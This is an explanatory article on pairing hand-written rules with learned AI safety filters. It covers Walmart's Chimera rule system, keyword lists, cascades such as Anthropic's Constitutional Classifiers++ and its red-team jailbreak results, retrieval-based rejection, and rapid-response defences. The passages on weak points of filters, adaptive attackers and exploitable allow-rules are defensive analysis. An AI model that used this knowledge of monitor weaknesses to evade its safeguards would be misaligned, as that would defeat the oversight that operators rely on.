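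There is some evidence that reasoning helps more when the policy varies. In Song and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-35B's Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased the time per item from 0.12 to 13.1 seconds. In GMP's test of changing policies, it raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average F1 from 60% to 65% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 57% to 55%. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tried to keep the benefit while reducing the time by replacing written reasoning with ten internal steps. Their filter ran about 11 times faster than a model of similar size that writes its reasoning, and averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks.

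Written reasoning can also make verdicts less consistent. A conventional classifier normally gives the same text the same score, but a model that samples its reasoning may reach a different verdict on a second run. When Na regenerated the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for about 5% of inputs. The figure may be lower for ordinary traffic, since benchmarks contain many difficult cases.

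A reviewer can read the reasoning, but it may not be the real basis for the verdict. Na found that the model's internal activations already indicated the verdict near the start of the reasoning. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Li and colleagues' filter lists the clauses an item violates, which a reviewer can check against the text, but nobody can read the filter's internal steps. Song and colleagues' labels are easier to audit because a reviewer can check each recorded fact and rerun the rule. That audit covers only the training labels, so a filter trained on them can still make mistakes that nobody can trace to a clause.

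## What can hand-written rules do that a learned filter cannot?

A hand-written rule changes the verdict only on texts that match its condition, and anyone can check which texts those are. A deployer can edit a policy-reading model's instructions in minutes, but can't be sure which verdicts the edit will change. Companies relied on the predictability of rules long before chatbots, and they also learned that a large collection of rules creates a lot of work.

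### Chimera, a product classifier at Walmart

In the early 2010s, engineers at WalmartLabs, Walmart's technology division, built Chimera to sort millions of products into more than 5,000 types, such as "rings" and "area rugs" (Sun, Rampalli and colleagues, *Chimera*, 2014). *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) uses the system to explain why companies kept writing rules when they could train classifiers instead.

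The first version used only learned classifiers. Walmart required at least 92% of the assigned types to be correct, because the type determined where a product appeared on its website, and the classifiers fell short. An analyst could label only about 100 products a day, since choosing among 5,000 types often took research. Sun and colleagues calculated that 200 examples of each type would require a million labels and cost $770,000 at $10 an hour. They found that writing enough rules to cover every type was too slow as well, so they combined rules with classifiers.

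The analysts who wrote the rules had little or no programming training. Some rules assigned a type to any product whose title matched a text pattern, such as `rings? → rings`, where the question mark makes the "s" optional. Others excluded a type. For example, the classifiers kept labelling necklace pendants as necklaces because many necklaces in the training data had "necklace" in their titles. An analyst could fix this with `pendant → NOT necklace`.

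An analyst could write 30 to 50 simple rules a day. Patterns with many synonyms could take hours, because the analyst had to search product titles for every alternative. The pattern for motor oil had 13 alternatives for the word "motor" alone. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues built a tool that suggested synonyms, and analysts who tried it on 25 patterns averaged 4 minutes per pattern. By March 2014, Chimera had 20,459 rules for 4,930 product types, while its 852,000 training examples covered only 3,663 types.

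Suganthan G.C. and colleagues report that 92% to 93% of the assigned types were correct across more than 16 million products. The system declined to classify less than 10% of the products. These figures are good evidence that the whole system worked, but we can't tell from them how much the rules contributed, because analysts were also adding training examples and crowd workers were checking samples of the output.

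Some of Walmart's reasons for using rules are weaker today. Its analysts struggled to collect representative examples of handbags because vendors also called them satchels, purses and totes, but a current language model already associates these words. Chimera's success is also poor evidence of how rules perform against adversaries, because vendors had little reason to disguise a ring as something else.

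### Why a rule can be changed in isolation

The advantages that remain come from the way a rule works. Let f(x) be the learned filter's verdict on a text x, and let R be the set of texts that match a new blocking rule. With the rule in place, the verdict is

verdict(x) = block if x is in R, and f(x) otherwise

If the rule matches 50 of a million daily exchanges, it can add at most 50 wrong flags a day. An analyst can count and read those matches in yesterday's traffic before switching the rule on. Retraining has no such limit because it can change the score of every text. When a linear probe's weights change from w to w′, the score of a text with input vector x changes by (w′ − w)·x, plus any change in the constant, so texts unrelated to the new examples may cross the threshold.

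A rule is also easy to undo. If one misclassified many products, Walmart's analysts could disable it with little effect on the rest of Chimera, while disabling a learned classifier might affect thousands of product types. Analysts could also use a rule to suspend part of the system. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues give the example of a new vendor that describes clothes in unfamiliar words. Walmart might then have to stop classifying clothes until someone fixes the problem.

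A rule needs no training examples because a person supplies the knowledge directly. Anyone who knows that only books have ISBNs can write a rule that classifies every item with an ISBN as a book. Similarly, a rule in an AI filter might look for the title of a leaked document or the address of a fraudulent website.

When a rule blocks something, the system can record which rule matched, and an auditor can confirm that the text meets the rule's condition. Walmart sometimes needed this kind of explanation for legal reasons, such as when classifying medicines. A reasoning model also gives an explanation, but as the previous section described, it may not be the real basis for the model's verdict. The record of a matched rule doesn't explain why anyone wanted to block such texts.

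A rule that checks only the text gives the same result on that text even after the learned filter is retrained or the watched model is updated. Neither a retrained classifier nor a model that samples its reasoning can guarantee this consistency. Rules therefore suit requirements that allow no exceptions, such as never printing a particular password.

### One incident, two repairs

Suppose a chatbot that searches the web starts giving a bank's customers a helpline number that belongs to fraudsters. The learned filter misses the problem because the answer is worded just like a correct one. An analyst could block the number the same morning:

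1. At 9:00, a customer reports the number. The analyst searches the past week's exchanges and finds 40 answers that recommend it.
2. At 9:30, the analyst writes a rule that blocks any answer containing those ten digits in order, whatever spaces, dashes or brackets separate them. At the Walmart analysts' rate, a simple rule takes 10 to 16 minutes.
3. At 9:45, the analyst runs the rule on the same week's traffic. It matches 43 answers, which are the 40 harmful ones and three that warned customers not to call the number.
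4. At 10:30, a colleague approves the rule, accepting that it will block a few useful warnings, and it takes effect.

Retraining would take longer, mostly because the team would have to label new examples. Forty answers with the same number are too few to teach a classifier the difference between correct and fraudulent numbers, so suppose the team wants 1,000 varied examples. Two analysts who each label 100 a day would need five working days. The training itself might take only minutes. In *EGS*, Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a small text classifier for school chatbots that needed 40 seconds per pass through its training data on one graphics processor. The team would then have to test the new filter and choose a threshold.

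The rule therefore takes an hour and a half, while retraining takes about a week, during which roughly 40 more customers would get the wrong number. The retrained filter might still fail, because nothing in the wording distinguishes one number from another. It might learn to flag every answer that contains a phone number.

This example favours rules because the harmful item is a fixed string. If the problem were requests for help writing fraudulent messages, a rule written in the same hour and a half would catch only the wordings the analyst thought of. Retraining is also faster than it used to be, because language models can generate many of the training examples. The analyst could add the number to a policy-reading model's instructions as quickly as writing the rule, although the model's verdicts would be less predictable.

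Suganthan G.C. and colleagues treated many rules as temporary. They called the analysts' quick fixes "shallow behavioral modification" and the programmers' later work on the classifiers "deep therapy".

### Missed harm and blocked innocents

A hand-written rule matches words, so it can miss the same meaning expressed in other words. Fei and colleagues added a learned classifier partly because keyword filters tend to miss irony, metaphorical abuse and small changes of wording. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that a pattern filter and a model's own safety training produced equivalent refusals on a fixed set of attacks. It also cautions that good results on a fixed set may not hold once attackers alter their prompts, because phrase lists match keywords rather than meaning.

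Adding more words to a list catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a list of 6,178 scientific terms for finding documents related to biological risks, so that developers could keep them out of a model's training data. A language model proposed the terms, and the researchers kept those with at least 40% of their occurrences in risk-related papers. In each of two tests, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant in one test and 44% in the other. A developer may accept that error rate when discarding training documents, but it would be much worse if each flag meant refusing a user.

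Fei and colleagues had the same problem with about 20,000 harmful keywords for their school system. They ranked the keywords by how much more often each one appeared in harmful examples than in harmless ones:

score = [(harmful with keyword + 1) / (harmful without keyword + 1)] / [(harmless with keyword + 1) / (harmless without keyword + 1)]

Adding one to each count prevents division by zero. If a keyword appears in 100 of 10,000 harmful examples and 1 of 10,000 harmless ones, its score is (101/9,901)/(2/10,000), or about 51.

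If the same rates held on a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, a rule that blocked the keyword would catch one harmful exchange a day and block about 100 harmless ones, even though the keyword is about 100 times as common in harmful exchanges.

Fei and colleagues started with the top 5% of keywords and revised the selection using expert review and feedback from deployment. They kept only 350 keywords for immediate blocking. Phrases such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes" had high scores but also appeared in ordinary school questions, such as how hate speech differs from free speech.

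*FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a list of about 100,000 banned words and phrases used to screen a medical chatbot's output. A language model first wrote messages on forbidden topics. Software then extracted phrases of up to three words from them and dropped any that caused a false alarm on a set of 20,000 harmless messages. On 9,178 test messages, the list had a precision of 98.7%, a recall of 90.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.38%. The filter checked each message in about 4 milliseconds and needed a tenth of one processor core.

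More than half of the test messages were about forbidden topics. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would give a precision of 40%. Users also judge whole conversations, and in production the share of conversations with a false alarm was about 1.8 times the per-message false-alarm rate.

Some groups are more likely than others to use the words on a filter's list, or to have those words used about them. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and several learned filters on sentences from the web. The table gives the share of sentences each flagged.

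| System | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-vocabulary list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are high because the comparison covers only sentences that a word list or one of two older classifiers had already flagged. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the word lists and older classifiers flagged, and 91.3% of those the three newer learned filters in the table flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary text, let alone to chatbot traffic.

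The learned filters flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. The ratio for the sexual-vocabulary list was 1.6, so replacing the list with one of these filters would not have removed the disparity. An analyst could find the responsible words in the list and delete them, but changing the learned filters would require new training data.

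Keyword rules can also distort measurements of a filter's performance. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) used a keyword detector to count a model's refusals of harmless questions. One of the three responses it counted as refusals was a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

### How a collection of rules deteriorates

Rules that work well separately can cause errors together. Suppose an analyst adds the rule `key rings? → NOT rings` to stop Chimera from classifying key rings as jewellery. If another rule has correctly classified a silver ring sold with a free key ring, the new rule removes that classification, although both rules work as intended. The order of the rules can also matter. Chimera always ran the rules that assigned types before those that ruled them out, so under certain assumptions the order within each group made no difference.

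Small error rates add up as well. If 1,000 rules each block one harmless exchange in 100,000, and no two block the same one, together they block 1% of harmless traffic, ten times the 0.1% false-positive rate of the learned filter in the first section's example. *FLAME* has an overall false-positive rate of 1.38% across 100,000 phrases. On average, each phrase causes about one false alarm in every seven million harmless messages, which is too few for any practical test of a single phrase to detect.

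Rules go out of date when the world changes. When Walmart divided "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", its rules for pants no longer applied to any existing type. In the fraud example, the phone company may eventually give the blocked number to a new customer. Output rules can also go out of date when a developer replaces the model they check. Bakulin and colleagues found that their phrase list depended strongly on which model had written the text used to build it, and they recommend building a new list for each model. Building a list takes a few hours on one processor, but the developer needs access to a version of the model without its own moderation.

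A rule set can grow too large for its team to maintain. Chimera's team usually had two or three analysts, and checking each of its 20,459 rules for five minutes a year would take one analyst about 213 eight-hour days. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues then generated another 100,000 rules automatically from labelled products. These reduced the number of products Chimera left unclassified by 18% while precision stayed at 92% or above, but the analysts reviewed the less reliable new rules only when they had time.

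### Upkeep

A later analyst can't safely change or delete a rule without knowing why it exists. Each rule therefore needs a written record and an owner, preferably a team, since individuals change jobs. The record for the fraud rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The answer contains the ten digits in order, ignoring spaces, dashes and brackets |
| Action | Block the answer |
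| Reason | Fraudsters use the number to impersonate the bank |
| Owner | Fraud team |
| Evidence | 40 harmful answers and 3 warnings in one week |
| Expiry | 90 days after activation, unless the owner renews it |

Before activation, the team should run the rule on live traffic without letting it block anything. A clean result on a small set of stored messages is weak evidence. If a rule matches none of n harmless messages, its false-positive rate q could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution of

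(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. For 20,000 messages that is 0.015%, or up to 150 wrong blocks a day on a service with a million harmless exchanges. A single day of live traffic on that service would reduce the limit to about three a day, assuming later traffic resembles that day's. The work is manageable because reviewers have to read only the exchanges that the rule matches.

Rules that rarely match are harder to evaluate after activation. If a rule matches one exchange in 100,000, a labelled test set of 10,000 exchanges will probably contain no matches. Labelling a separate sample for every rule avoids this, but 50 labels for each of Chimera's 20,459 rules would have required more than a million labels. Reviewers can reduce that number by counting each label towards every rule that matches the same item, but rare rules seldom overlap. Estimating one precision for the whole collection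 takes even fewer labels but can hide a bad rule. If 95% of all matches are correct, a rule that produces 1% of all matches could still be wrong every time.

Suganthan G.C. and colleagues consider none of these methods satisfactory. They suggest evaluating the rules with the most matches and alerting an analyst when an unevaluated rule starts to match many more items. A safety team could also review every match of a rare rule as it happens. A rule that matches twice a week would produce 30 labels in 15 weeks. If all 30 matches were correct, the calculation above would put the rule's precision at 90% or more with 95% confidence.

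To find redundant rules, engineers can run every rule on the same stored traffic and compare the matches. At Walmart, one analyst might write `jeans? → Jeans` while another wrote `denim.*jeans? → Jeans`, which requires the word "denim" earlier in the product title. Every title that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one, so the longer rule adds nothing. Merging two rules that overlap only partly isn't always an improvement. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues found that analysts took longer to work out which part of a merged rule had caused a mistake.

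Expiry dates force someone to decide whether a rule is still useful. The fraud rule can simply lapse if its owner doesn't renew it, because the number may soon belong to someone else. Someone should review rules against attackers' tactics before they lapse, even if they no longer match anything. In the spam simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary returned to old tactics once the filter stopped treating them as suspicious. The rule's owner can run the current learned filter on the rule's past matches and keep the rule if the filter still misses some of them.

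## How are rules and learned filters combined?

Adding a rule to a learned filter improves accuracy only if the rule catches harm that the filter misses or clears harmless exchanges that the filter would block. The benefit also depends on how engineers combine the two. They can let either one block an exchange, require both to agree to block it, pass suspicious cases from one to the other, or use rules to train, inform or overrule the filter. Each arrangement fails in a different way when conditions change.

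### Blocking if either part flags

Suppose a classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a rule has rates of 30% and 0.02%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the rule matches 30% of the harmful exchanges the classifier misses as well as 30% of those it catches, and likewise for harmless exchanges. An exchange gets through only if both parts pass it:

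true-positive rate = 1 − 0.10 × 0.70 = 93%

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.999 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.12%

The table applies these rates to a service with a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful.

| Arrangement | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Rule alone | 30% | 0.02% | 30 | about 200 |
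| Either flags | 93% | 0.12% | 93 | about 1,200 |
| Both flag | 27% | 0.00002% | 27 | about 0.2 |

The estimated combined total depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Of 1,000 harmful exchanges, the classifier catches 900 and the rule catches 300, so together they catch 900 plus however many of those 300 the classifier missed.

| Rule's catches that the classifier missed | Caught in total | True-positive rate |
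|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90% |
| 30 (independent errors) | 930 | 93% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% |

The combined true-positive rate can therefore be anywhere from 90% to 100%, although the rule catches 30% of harm in every case. The false-positive rate can only range from 0.1% to 0.12%. An operator who tests the two parts separately knows roughly how many extra users the rule will block, but not whether it will catch any extra harm.

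*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that two learned layers, a watched model's own refusals and a separate filter, overlap heavily in what they catch. Llama Guard 3 caught only 5% of 105 harmful requests that the model had answered, compared with an average of 30% on 24 other benchmarks. Fine-tuning the filter on more harmful examples raised its catch rate from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of harmless prompts with indirect wording. Adding harmless examples reduced those false alarms to 1.3% and left recall at 90.5%, although the filter still flagged about 30% of the harmless but alarming prompts in XSTest. A second layer is more useful if engineers build it to catch what the first layer misses, and the same should apply to rules.

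NVIDIA lets any of several parts block a request in the guardrail for Cosmos (2025), a family of models that generate video for uses such as training robots:

1. Software reduces each word of the prompt to its root form and looks it up in a list of forbidden words. One match rejects the prompt.
2. Aegis, a version of Llama Guard that NVIDIA fine-tuned, checks the prompt for categories such as violence and criminal planning. It can catch a harmful prompt that contains no forbidden word.
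3. After the model generates a video, a classifier checks every frame and rejects the whole video if it flags one.
4. A face detector finds faces larger than 20 by 20 pixels, and the system pixelates them.

The order of the first two steps changes how much computation is needed but not the verdict, because a flag from either one blocks the prompt.

False positives accumulate in this arrangement, as they do in a large collection of rules. If the frame classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless frames, and its errors were independent, it would reject 1.2% of harmless 120-frame videos. Neighbouring frames look alike, so its errors would tend to occur together and the real figure would be lower. NVIDIA's red team examined more than 10,000 prompts with their videos and also attacked each part separately. NVIDIA did not report how much the word list caught that Aegis missed.

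### Blocking only if both parts flag

Requiring both the rule and the classifier to flag content almost eliminates false positives in the example, but the filter then catches only 27% of harm. Even with a perfect classifier, it could not catch more than the 30% that the rule matches. An attacker also needs to evade only one of the two.

A broad rule works better here than a narrow one. Suppose a rule matches 98% of harmful exchanges and 20% of harmless ones. It would be useless on its own, but if its errors are independent of the classifier's, requiring both to flag an exchange gives a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 0.02%. On the service above, precision rises from about 8% to 31%, and the filter misses only about two more harmful exchanges a day.

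Facebook used rules this way in the Immune System, which ran 25 billion checks a day in 2011. Stein and colleagues describe a layer of logical rules, called policies, on top of the classifiers. One policy moved a message to the spam folder only if all of these conditions held:

- The item was a private message.
- It contained at least one link.
- A classifier for fake accounts gave a score above 0.41.
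- A classifier for harmful links gave a score above 0.74.

Analysts could change a policy without restarting the system or retraining a classifier. Noisy training data sometimes produced a classifier that was inaccurate overall but excellent on a narrower set of items, and analysts could restrict it to that set. Stein and colleagues report that such restrictions can greatly increase precision with little loss of recall, but they publish no measurements.

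These policies can also go out of date. If spammers stop including links, the policy above no longer catches them, however suspicious their accounts are. If retraining lowers every score from the fake-account classifier by 0.1, fewer accounts reach the 0.41 threshold, even though nobody has edited the policy. Facebook's example policy names a dated version of each classifier, so engineers can keep each threshold with the version they chose it for.

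### Escalating from a cheap stage to an expensive one

In a cascade, an inexpensive first stage checks every item and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate stage. If the first stage uses c₁ units of computation per item, the second uses c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the items, then

average computation per item = c₁ + e × c₂

If the first stage needs a third as much computation per item as the second and escalates 10% of items, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the second stage on everything.

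The first stage can have a high false-positive rate, because users don't get a refusal unless the second stage also flags the exchange. But if only the second stage can block, the system misses any harm that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 92% of those, the cascade catches about 90%.

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a Google system that combined models, rules and human review to detect advertisements involving counterfeit goods, phishing, false medical claims and other abuses. For abuses that a single model could not identify precisely enough, the system used a cascade, in which one coarse model removed the clearly harmless advertisements and separate models then checked the rest for each type of abuse.

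The engineers kept to two stages because tuning a longer cascade took too much manual work. At high precision, the cascades had much better recall than single models on three difficult types of abuse, but the published graphs use rescaled values, so the size of the gain is unknown. Retraining could change what a model's scores meant, so the engineers automatically converted the scores to probabilities instead of readjusting thresholds by hand each time.

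The system applied the automated models' high-confidence decisions, and trained experts could review the uncertain cases. Sculley and colleagues had tried cheaper crowd workers, but the workers' labels weren't good enough.

The experts also wrote rules, and the engineers were surprised by how precise these were. The rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact but let Google respond to a new kind of attack within minutes. Google used software to monitor each rule and removed those that stopped working. The 4% figure doesn't measure what Google would have lost without the rules, because the classifiers might have caught some of the same advertisements later.

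A cascade can also let the first stage classify cases as either harmful or harmless when it is confident. Kramár and colleagues consulted a large language model only when a probe was uncertain. This combination sent less than 10% of cases to the language model and missed fewer harmful cases than the language model alone. One such cascade had a lower test loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cascade can outperform its more capable part only if the cheaper part is right in some cases where the more capable one is wrong.

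Drift in the first stage of a cascade is especially dangerous. In Shire and Kim's tests, one model update cut a frozen probe's true-positive rate to 36.5%. If that probe were the first stage, the whole system could catch at most 36.5% of harmful traffic, even with a perfect second stage. If the probe's scores rose instead, it would escalate more traffic, and someone would probably notice the extra computation.

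### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, is the most thoroughly documented cascade for an AI model. Cunningham and colleagues reached the final design in several steps:

1. Red-teamers found weaknesses in the previous generation's separate input and output filters, partly because the output filter did not see the question.
2. A single exchange classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, was harder to get past but needed 50% more computation.
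3. A two-stage cascade put a smaller exchange classifier in front of one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller classifier escalated about 10% of traffic.
4. The final system replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the two scores before the logistic function turns them into probabilities:

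z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, and a classifier score of −1 to 27%. The combined score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, or about 66%. The verdict depends on how confident each part is, whereas a rule requiring both to flag would use only whether each score passes its threshold.

Averaging filters' scores helps if the filters make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. The gain may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison using the same exchanges they used to measure it.

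They red-teamed all four systems and defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation, relative to previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
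|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier two-stage cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

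The improvement in the flag rate is less clear. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, a reduction of 87%. But the previous-generation filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%, and compared with those the reduction is about a third. The final system also flagged more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused, which includes any correct refusals.

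Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to get past, but weaker evidence that it is harder to get past than the other systems. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming independent attempts. The bounty's structure and questions also changed between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

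Both stages of Constitutional Classifiers++ are learned filters, and the paper does not test hand-written rules. Its results support combining learned filters through cascades and averaging, but they are not evidence that adding a word list or text pattern would improve the system.

### Rules as classifier inputs

Engineers can also give a rule's result to a classifier as one of its inputs, and training determines how much it counts. Google's advertising classifiers used hand-crafted features for particular policies. Facebook's classifiers used features that engineers wrote as short expressions, such as the highest spam score of any website a message linked to.

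In a naive Bayes classifier, the spam-filtering method described earlier, a match with the example rule would add

log(0.30 / 0.0002) = log 1,500 ≈ 7.3

to the log odds of harm. The absence of a match would subtract only about 0.4. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, a match alone raises the probability of harm to about 13%, so the classifier would need other evidence before it could be confident. A rule that blocks every match would be wrong 87% of the time.

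The disadvantage is that the classifier may pass a text that matches the rule, so this arrangement doesn't suit requirements that allow no exceptions. The rule and the classifier also become dependent on each other. Suppose a suspicious phrase becomes a popular joke, and the rule matches 2% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.02%. A match should then add only log(0.30/0.02) ≈ 2.7, but the classifier keeps adding 7.3 until someone retrains it. Facebook had a similar problem when changes to its website altered the meaning of a feature and broke classifiers that used it.

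### Rules as training labels

Rules can also label the examples that train a classifier. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does this. Experts write labelling functions, short programs that assign a label to an item or abstain. In one medical task, a function looked for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. The system estimates how accurate each function is, combines their votes into a probability for each label, and trains a classifier on the results.

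Surprisingly, Snorkel can estimate the functions' accuracy without correct labels, by using how often they agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three rules label every item, make independent mistakes, and are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items. If two of them have accuracies a and b, then

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose rules A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. For rule A, this gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If A is better than chance, 2a − 1 = 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

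If two word lists share many entries, they also share mistakes, and their frequent agreement makes both seem more accurate than they are. Snorkel is therefore also designed to estimate such dependencies.

The trained classifier can recognise harm that none of the rules match. If a rule labels messages that contain one fraudulent phrase, the classifier can learn from their other words. Across the projects that Ratner and colleagues studied, Snorkel improved predictive performance by an average of 132% over earlier rule-based approaches and came within 3.6% of classifiers that used large hand-labelled datasets. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and those models performed 45.5% better on average than models based on seven hours of hand labelling.

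These projects covered tasks such as extracting facts from medical text and analysing images, where no adversaries were adapting to the classifier. Safety filters also have to find much rarer items. On the million-exchange service, the example rule would match 30 harmful exchanges and about 200 harmless ones, so most of its "harmful" labels would be wrong. In a collection where 10% of items are harmful, more than 99% of the same rule's "harmful" labels would be correct. Rules with these error rates can therefore supply useful labels only if engineers apply them to a source where harmful examples are common.

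A classifier also learns any mistake that the rules make consistently. If every rule treats a slang term as harmful, the classifier probably will too. Deleting the faulty rules doesn't correct the classifier, so engineers have to relabel the data and train the classifier again.

### Rules that override a classifier

A rule that always blocks its matches gives the same verdicts as the "either" arrangement. A rule that always allows its matches can remove a known group of false positives. For example, a company might exempt its own published safety manuals from a chemical-weapons filter. If an exchange matches both kinds of rule, someone has to decide which takes precedence.

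Suppose an allowing rule matches 30% of the classifier's 1,000 daily false flags and 1% of harmful exchanges. It removes 300 false flags and lets through about one more harmful exchange a day. But if attackers discover the rule and half of all harmful exchanges match it, the filter catches 45 of 100 harmful exchanges instead of 90. An allowing rule should depend on something outsiders can't easily imitate, such as the verified identity of a document, rather than a phrase anyone can type.

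A classifier's prediction can also trigger an override. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a text is safe, which categories of harm it contains, and which attack strategies it uses. Fixed rules let the category and strategy predictions override the main safety verdict. People wrote these rules, but the system is only as predictable as the learned predictions it uses.

### Blocking by similarity to stored examples

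A stored example works somewhat like a rule that matches by meaning instead of exact words. *RAR* (Retrieval Augmented Rejection; Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) adapts this idea to chatbots that look up documents before answering. The operator adds "negative documents" that describe harmful intentions to the chatbot's document collection. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the most similar documents and refuses to answer if enough of them are negative or if a negative one ranks high enough.

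An operator can respond to a new scam by adding a document, without retraining, and a reviewer can see which document caused a refusal. But people can't predict what will match, as they can with a text pattern, because similarity depends on a learned text encoder. Replacing the encoder could change which questions match each stored document.

Buonocore and Parimbelli tested RAR on questions from HarmfulQA, a public dataset, using negative documents written by a language model. They also tested applying RAR first and passing the remaining questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could still refuse them.

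| System | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 2.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 6.7% | 82.2% |
| RAR | 88.8% | 27.0% | 78.8% |
| RAR, then Claude | 90.8% | 28.1% | 79.0% |

RAR missed 11.2% of harmful questions and Claude missed 30.6%. If their errors had been independent, together they would have blocked 96.6% (1 − 0.112 × 0.306), but they blocked 90.8%. Claude refused only about 18% of the harmful questions that RAR missed, compared with 69% of harmful questions overall. The test set had only about 200 harmful questions, so Claude caught about four that RAR missed.

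Adding RAR to Claude raised the share of harmful questions caught and the share of harmless questions refused by 21.4 percentage points each. On 10,000 questions, 100 of them harmful, that would mean about 21 more catches and more than 2,000 more refusals of harmless questions. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer mistakes, because the harmless test questions covered the same topics as the harmful ones. But Buonocore and Parimbelli chose RAR's thresholds after looking at the test results, which probably made it look better. RAR also needs a negative document for every kind of harm the operator wants to block.

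### Does adding rules to an AI filter help?

Little controlled evidence shows that hand-written rules improve a learned AI filter. A direct test would run the same classifier on the same traffic with and without the rules, lowering the classifier's threshold in the version without rules until both versions flagged the same share of harmless exchanges. Otherwise, the version with rules could catch more harmful exchanges only because it also flagged more harmless ones.

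The closest evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways to block six families of attacks after seeing a few examples of each. The three language models it tested were already guarded by Llama Guard 2. In one method, a language model wrote text patterns and revised them to match the attacks but not harmless prompts. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2. Both methods used many generated variations of the examples.

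With one example from each attack family, text patterns and fine-tuning both reduced the success rate of known attacks more than 15-fold, and fine-tuning reduced it more than 240-fold. On new variants, fine-tuning still reduced the success rate more than 15-fold, but the text patterns did much worse. This suggests that text patterns can be a useful quick repair when a guard is out of date. However, a language model wrote the patterns instead of people, and Peng and colleagues did not test whether they added anything once the guard was retrained.

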